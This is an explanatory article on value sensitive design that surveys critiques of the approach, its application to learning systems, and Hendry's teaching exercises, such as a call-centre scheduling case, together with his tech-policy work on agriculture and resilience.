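Borning and Muller argued in 2012 that VSD's claims went too far and discouraged people from adopting it. They criticized, among other things, the position that certain values are universal, even if cultures express them differently. They also worried about lists of values. Friedman and Kahn had published one in 2003 with 12 entries, including privacy, trust, autonomy and calmness. Friedman and Kahn offered the list as examples, but other researchers objected that any such list gives the values on it a higher standing than the rest. Research with older Australians led one team to propose adding "freedom".

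Borning and Muller's other two complaints were that publications gave participants too little voice and that researchers wrote as though they had no point of view. Borning and Muller wanted researchers to say who they were.

In *The future of value sensitive design*, Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020) reply that VSD has since absorbed many of these recommendations. It became good practice to include a "Researcher Stance" section, in which authors describe their background, their relation to the participants and any personal values readers should know about. In one of these sections, a team working in Rwanda explained that it was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations, and described its partnership with a local Quaker organisation that ran healing workshops.

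Such statements help readers judge a study, but they do not change who controls it. Borning and four others took up this problem in Leiden. In their contribution to the grand challenges, they wrote that VSD's theory and projects "have not directly addressed the issue of power". Many project teams had assumed that existing laws, organisational policies and their own habits would lead to the right result. Researchers also decide whom to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding. Woelfer went further than disclosure by asking elected youth councils to approve her studies, because the councils could have refused.

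### Systems that learn

Most VSD methods assume that designers can build support for a value into a technology and expect it to stay there. In 2021 Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel identified two ways machine learning challenges this assumption. People may not understand how a system learned to do what it does, and a system that keeps adapting may lose the values its designers built into it.

The Leiden group on intelligent algorithms had raised similar concerns, and added that a few designers can now affect very many people and that automated systems act too fast for anyone to supervise each decision. It even suggested treating some algorithms as stakeholders. That suggestion needs more defence than the group gives it. Designers consult stakeholders because stakeholders have interests that matter, and a system's influence on people does not show that it has interests.

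Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to VSD. Designers would adopt existing principles for socially beneficial AI as norms and derive requirements from them. They would distinguish values that a system must respect from those it should promote. They would also continue VSD throughout the system's life, watching for unintended effects and redesigning the system when necessary.

The last proposal extends the 2017 survey's advice to evaluate a system after its release and to design it so that it can be changed later. Following that advice is mainly an organisational problem. Somebody needs the money and authority to keep monitoring the system and, if necessary, withdraw it, and a research team usually has neither once its grant has ended.

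### Evidence and use in industry

In 2015 Friedman and Hendry had proposed their own list of 15 grand challenges for VSD. It included power, value tensions and use in industry, but not evaluation, which the Leiden workshop added. Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas wrote the evaluation challenge. They explain that early projects only had to prove that designers could take values into account at all, since many people said it was impossible. The work on cookies met that standard. It is harder to show that a team has taken values into account well, or that the results are better than those of ordinary design.

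A failed project may not settle the matter either, because the fault could lie with the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed problem. These are particularly hard to tell apart because VSD has no fixed procedure. Friedman and Vermaas suggest collecting failed as well as successful cases, and testing whether stakeholders find VSD designs more acceptable than others. They also list convincing particular audiences that VSD works as a possible strategy, but doing so would not be evidence that VSD produces better technology.

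Companies present a related difficulty. The Leiden group that wrote about industry included Sarah Spiekermann, whose work Hendry and his co-authors cite alongside the IEEE standard. The group called for "concrete guidelines for every stage of system design" and defined roles and responsibilities, and asked whether firms might need a chief value officer. This is close to the kind of prescription that the 2021 article avoids. A company could write its own procedure within VSD's looser framework, but it would have to supply the detail the group wanted.

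In their 2020 paper, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that value sensitive design has had much more success among researchers than in industry. They ask what data researchers should start collecting to judge, after five, ten or twenty years, whether the approach has improved computing.

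## Teaching design and working on technology policy

If companies have been slow to take up VSD, one response is to teach it to students before they start work. Hendry has taught it to hundreds of students at the University of Washington and has published class exercises for other teachers to adapt. He has also co-written policy papers on farming and resilience.

### Eight perspectives in ten weeks

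In 2008 Hendry and Friedman described an introductory course called Theories and Practice of Design for Information Systems. Some students hoped to become expert designers, while others needed specialised methods for a field of research. All faced a large literature in which writers approached design from many directions, any of which might be useful.

Hendry and Friedman organized their ten-week course around eight "design perspectives" rather than running it as a studio course, where students learn by making things, or a methods course, which trains them in techniques. Each perspective came with readings, key questions and activities, so students both studied a way of thinking about design and tried it out.

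The works they cite differ widely. Christopher Alexander collected reusable solutions to recurring problems in buildings and towns. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell modelled skilled computer users closely enough to predict how long a task would take them. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that planning problems have no right answers, only better and worse ones. They also cite VSD. A student who had read only Card and his colleagues might suppose that every design problem includes a measurable task, and reading Rittel and Webber would correct that.

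Covering eight perspectives in ten weeks leaves students little more than a week for each, which is enough to learn what a perspective draws attention to but hardly enough to become good at using it. Hendry and Friedman drew lessons about how to get students moving between theory and practice, a subject Hendry took up again in the 2021 article on kinds of design knowledge.

### Technology and policy as one design problem

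Twelve years later, Hendry's *Designing Tech Policy* (2020) set out four exercises for classes in which students learn to build things. The university's Tech Policy Lab, founded in 2013 by faculty from computer science, information science and law, published it.

Hendry argues that every tool makes some goals easier to reach and others harder, although technical students may treat a project as value-neutral. People and institutions adapt to a tool with new habits and rules, which then shape the next technology. He defines policy broadly enough to include international law, tax systems, family rules and norms among friends. He considers a policy a kind of tool because it also makes some actions possible and others difficult.

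His simplest example is a drone that must stay out of the way of aircraft. An engineer can fit a sensor and a chip that limit its altitude, and a regulator can ban drones near an airport. A law against tampering with the chip combines the two approaches, since the altitude limit is of little use if owners can remove it.

Rules can also come before inventions. Car makers innovate to meet fuel-economy targets, entrepreneurs lobby to change pet-sitting laws before they launch a business, and engineers design racing bicycles that only just satisfy the Olympic regulations.

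Each exercise has background reading, a design activity with an open-ended brief, and questions for reflection. Hendry wrote them for a 110-minute class, but teachers have shortened one to 50 minutes for 150 undergraduates and expanded one into a project of 10 to 15 hours.

Students act first and reflect afterwards. The brief is deliberately ambiguous, so they have to choose their own problem within it, often before they understand the issues. Hendry takes this approach from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work and whom the 2008 course also cited. The idea is that people come to understand a design problem by trying to solve it. One risk is that a group may keep its first guess about the problem even when reflection reveals a difficulty, because 110 minutes leaves little time to start again.

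The other main commitment is "progress, not perfection". Students work with incomplete information and a simplified process, so that wanting to get everything right doesn't stop them from acting. Hendry's slides for a talk that year, *The "Drones Okay" Playground* (2020), list the phrase among VSD's theoretical constructs, along with stakeholders and value tensions.

The talk was about the first of the four exercises, in which students plan a playground where people can fly drones while others use the swings or mind a grandchild. They sketch the place, write its rules and specify the drones. They may also conclude that the best plan is to ban drones. The other exercises deal with work schedules, abuse through smart-home devices, and neighbours who share washing machines through an app.

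### Four methods in simplified form

Hendry gives students four methods from the VSD collection and demonstrates the first three on electronic health records. In a stakeholder analysis, students list the direct and indirect stakeholders, then choose a few and justify the choice. He points out two kinds of indirect stakeholder that are easy to forget: the bystander, such as a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture, and the data subject, such as a driver whose number plate a police camera records. Stakeholders are defined by their roles, which can change. A doctor who falls ill becomes a patient, and patients become direct stakeholders once the system lets them read their own records.

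In value source analysis, students trace each value to the project, the designers or the stakeholders. In Hendry's example, insurance companies pay for the records system and want to support doctors, so the team prioritizes paternalism, acting for patients' good with little or no involvement from them. Some of the designers are libertarians who dislike this, and the patients want to see their records. Writing down the sources shows that paternalism came from the insurers funding the system, which a plain list of values would not show.

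The third method is co-evolution of technology and social structure. Hendry's example for reducing errors in the records pairs a technical feature, clearer typography for drug names, with a rule that doctor and patient review the drug list together every year. It also includes a penalty for doctors when someone finds a data entry error. The penalty could easily backfire, since it gives doctors a reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

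The last method is the value scenario. Researchers have written long ones, but about 200 words is enough in class. Hendry's example is about an imaginary phone app that lets a teenager who feels unsafe store messages and photographs as possible evidence.

### Scheduling call-centre workers

The exercise on work schedules begins with a job advertisement that offers shop workers a "flexible scheduling option" and then requires them to be able to work a flexible schedule, including mornings, evenings, weekends and the day after Thanksgiving. "Flexible" first means that the worker chooses the hours, and then that the employer does.

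Hendry then explains workforce management systems, the software that makes the second kind of flexibility practical. These systems have two parts. One is a forecasting algorithm, which uses machine learning to predict how many staff a business will need and improves by adjusting the weight it gives each kind of data. For a coffee shop, it might predict a rush on Thursday from 6:45 p.m. because the evening will be dry, a school football game ends at 6:30 and a coupon is about to expire. It might look ten days ahead in 15-minute slices and revise its forecast every hour.

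The scheduling algorithm assigns people to shifts by searching for the schedule that scores highest on an objective function, here profit, while satisfying constraints including employment law, the forecast, business rules and each worker's availability. When a worker rules out Tuesday evenings, the algorithm has fewer schedules to choose from. This can lower the highest possible profit but can't raise it, so the ideal employee by this measure is one who is always on call.

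Hendry based this description on several patents, so it shows what the inventors had in mind rather than what a typical call centre runs.

Students act as a technology team hired to build such a system for a call centre. The centre is open from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. Pacific time, with offices in several time zones and staff who know about different products. The students must write a policy for regulating the system that covers which data the algorithms may use, which constraints count and in what order, and what happens when workers' needs conflict with the employer's.

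They start with a story of about 150 words about one worker. A group might write something like this:

> Rosa answers calls about home routers from eight until two, then collects her son from school. On Monday night the system offers her a Tuesday shift that ends at six. The last time she refused one, her hours fell the following week. She accepts and phones her mother, who cancels a medical appointment to fetch the boy. On Tuesday few people call. At three the system sends Rosa home, too late to collect her son herself, and she loses three hours' pay.

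The next step is to identify the stakeholders. Rosa and her supervisor are direct stakeholders, because they enter preferences and read schedules. Her son, her mother and the callers are indirect stakeholders. The callers never see the scheduling system, but they wait longer when it leaves the centre short of staff.

The call-centre exercise has no separate step for the sources of values, but the group can borrow one from Hendry's general methods:

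| Source | Value | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| The project, through the employer who pays for it | Efficiency | Enough staff with the right knowledge to answer the calls, at the lowest cost |
| The designers | Privacy | The algorithms use only data about work, and workers know what those data are |
| Rosa | Stability | She knows her hours early enough to arrange care for her son |

Efficiency conflicts with stability because the employer saves money by changing shifts late, while Rosa needs her shifts to stay the same. Under one possible rule, the centre would publish schedules two weeks ahead, and workers could refuse any later change without penalty. The matching technical requirement is that the scheduling algorithm treats a published shift as fixed unless the worker agrees to change it, and that neither algorithm uses past refusals as data.

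The rule and the requirement are both needed. Under the rule alone, the software could still learn to treat people who refuse extra shifts as poor prospects and quietly offer them fewer hours, while a supervisor could get around the software by telephone if there were only the requirement. The rule also changes what the team has to build. If its forecast covers only ten days, like the one in the coffee shop, the centre can't use it to set a schedule two weeks in advance. The team must either forecast further ahead, probably less accurately, or plan for a paid reserve of volunteers.

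Each group then reads its story to the class and presents one or two requirements. For homework, students can compare their policy with the Schedules That Work Act, a bill from the 2013–14 Congress. It would have let employees ask for changes to their hours and required employers to grant requests based on health, caregiving, training or a second job unless they had a genuine business reason to refuse.

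### What a short exercise can miss

Hendry acknowledges that in the short exercises students "rely on their intuitions" about the situation and the stakeholders, whereas a substantial project would involve reading, interviews or fieldwork. In the call-centre exercise, the suggested newspaper article about a real worker is optional.

People are best at intuiting the needs of others like themselves. Students at the University of Washington could probably imagine Rosa, but few would guess that homeless young people could see their campus as unsafe, as some did in the 2011 phone study. Groups also tend to invent stakeholders whose needs their designs can meet.

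Telling the story of a single worker also makes it easy to overlook her colleagues. If Rosa can refuse a late shift, somebody else has to take it, perhaps a colleague with no child who would also like to go home. A rule that ranks workers' reasons will push the worst hours towards those whose reasons rank lowest. The colleague uses the same system as Rosa and is just as much a direct stakeholder.

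The policy that students write also leaves out the objective function. It covers data, constraints and conflicts, so the algorithm still maximises profit within the limits they set. But unstable hours may cause people to quit, and replacing them costs money. If the team included that cost in the objective, or gave stable hours their own weight, the algorithm might no longer favour workers who are always on call. Students with the specialist knowledge that the brief assumes could reasonably be asked to try this.

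It is also unclear who would enforce the policy. The employer has hired the team that writes it, and a real employer could strike out any rule it disliked. A teacher could easily fix this by having one group play the employer and another play the workers.

The evidence that such teaching works consists mostly of reports that teachers use it. Hendry reports in *About the Instructional Case Studies* that over a thousand students have done the exercises, in settings ranging from workshops for middle school pupils to small sessions with senior designers and policymakers. This is a good sign that the material is practical. The material also helps fill a gap, because *Teaching for Values in Human–Computer Interaction* (2022) found that the field paid less attention to sharing concrete teaching resources than to workshops, papers and codes of ethics.

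Neither source measures what students learned or whether they later designed better systems at work. A modest test would be to give students a new brief before and after the course, then have markers who don't know which answers came first count the stakeholders and tensions in each. Hendry has experience with this kind of analysis from his study of students' drawings of search engines.

### Farm technology and resilience

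Hendry is a faculty associate of the Tech Policy Lab. He and six others, including Friedman and the law professor Ryan Calo, wrote the lab's 2022 paper on precision agriculture, which uses data and automation to grow more food more efficiently.

In the abstract of *Ways to Grow* (2022), the Tech Policy Lab accepts that the technology could cut costs and raise production, but objects that it serves an industrial model of farming built around "faster, more, and cheaper", reshapes the land to suit the machines, and makes the food supply unstable in new ways. For example, a software fault can ruin the harvest on a farm that depends on the software.

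*Agricultural policy is tech policy* (2022), the Tech Policy Lab's one-page summary for policymakers, recommends that governments protect farmers from digital disruptions that threaten harvest, storage and transport, and give them the legal and technical means to repair critical equipment. It also recommends that research money go to problems such as worn-out soil and dependence on hydrocarbons, and that governments fund "civic" agriculture, which prioritizes soil restoration, regional supply chains and local economies.

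The right to repair is the easiest of these to defend, because it helps farmers whatever one thinks of industrial agriculture. Civic agriculture needs a stronger argument. The summary attributes food shortages during the pandemic to a loss of resilience caused by precision agriculture, but outbreaks closed meatpacking plants and demand moved suddenly from restaurants to shops, which would have strained a low-tech food system too. Regional supply chains are also vulnerable, since a drought can hit a whole region at once. And if civic agriculture produces less or costs more, somebody has to pay for the added resilience.

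The Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025) records that the paper led to a meeting between a team from the lab and Maria Cantwell, a US senator from Washington State, but mentions no resulting change in law. In October 2022, two other contributors, Logler and Wanstreet, wrote about the subject for a wider audience in *The Tech Policy Debate Needs to Consider Agriculture*.

In 2023 the lab published a related method, *Resilience Grammar*, by Hendry and Friedman. It offers researchers, designers and policymakers a systematic way to trace how people and places respond to stress. Hendry and Friedman define seven types of statement, each joining the word "resilience" to an element with a connecting phrase, along the lines of "resilience to drought". The elements include stakeholders, values, stressors and assets. Tech Policy Lab suggests using the method to compare policies, analyse interviews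 and teach the public. The method is appealing because it forces people to be specific. A claim that a new tractor makes farming "more resilient", for example, leaves open whose farming the speaker means and what it is supposed to withstand.

### The 2026 podcast and Hendry's remarks on AI

In 2026 Hendry and Friedman appeared on "Ready, Test, Go", a podcast from the software-testing company Applause. Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) quotes them both. Friedman spoke about engineers who feel paralysed by moral questions and urged them to focus on progress. Hendry said that VSD starts from a commitment to the quality of work and to the human flourishing connected with it, and then adds methods and principles for applying them. He also said that "working definitions are your friend" and that organisations and design teams can get unstuck by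 writing them.

A working definition is a provisional statement of what a value means in one project. The employer and the worker can both support the "flexibility" in the job advertisement as long as it remains undefined. Once a team writes "workers can change their hours without penalty", anyone can check whether the software allows that. The advice is easy to follow, but whoever writes the definition gains an advantage, and a company that writes it alone may well define flexibility as workers' availability.

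Hendry's most direct comments on AI concern the same scheduling software. In *Designing Tech Policy*, he notes that data on workers' sleep or psychological well-being might greatly improve the forecasts and schedules, and that there may be no technical limit to what a company can collect. He suggests that, for the sake of human dignity or the public interest, "perhaps some data should not be collected and used by algorithms", and leaves students to decide which data. Elsewhere in the book he mentions bans on fully autonomous weapons, limits on facial recognition and demands for rules on AI in hiring, but as examples of how policy responds to technology, not as his own positions.

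He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.
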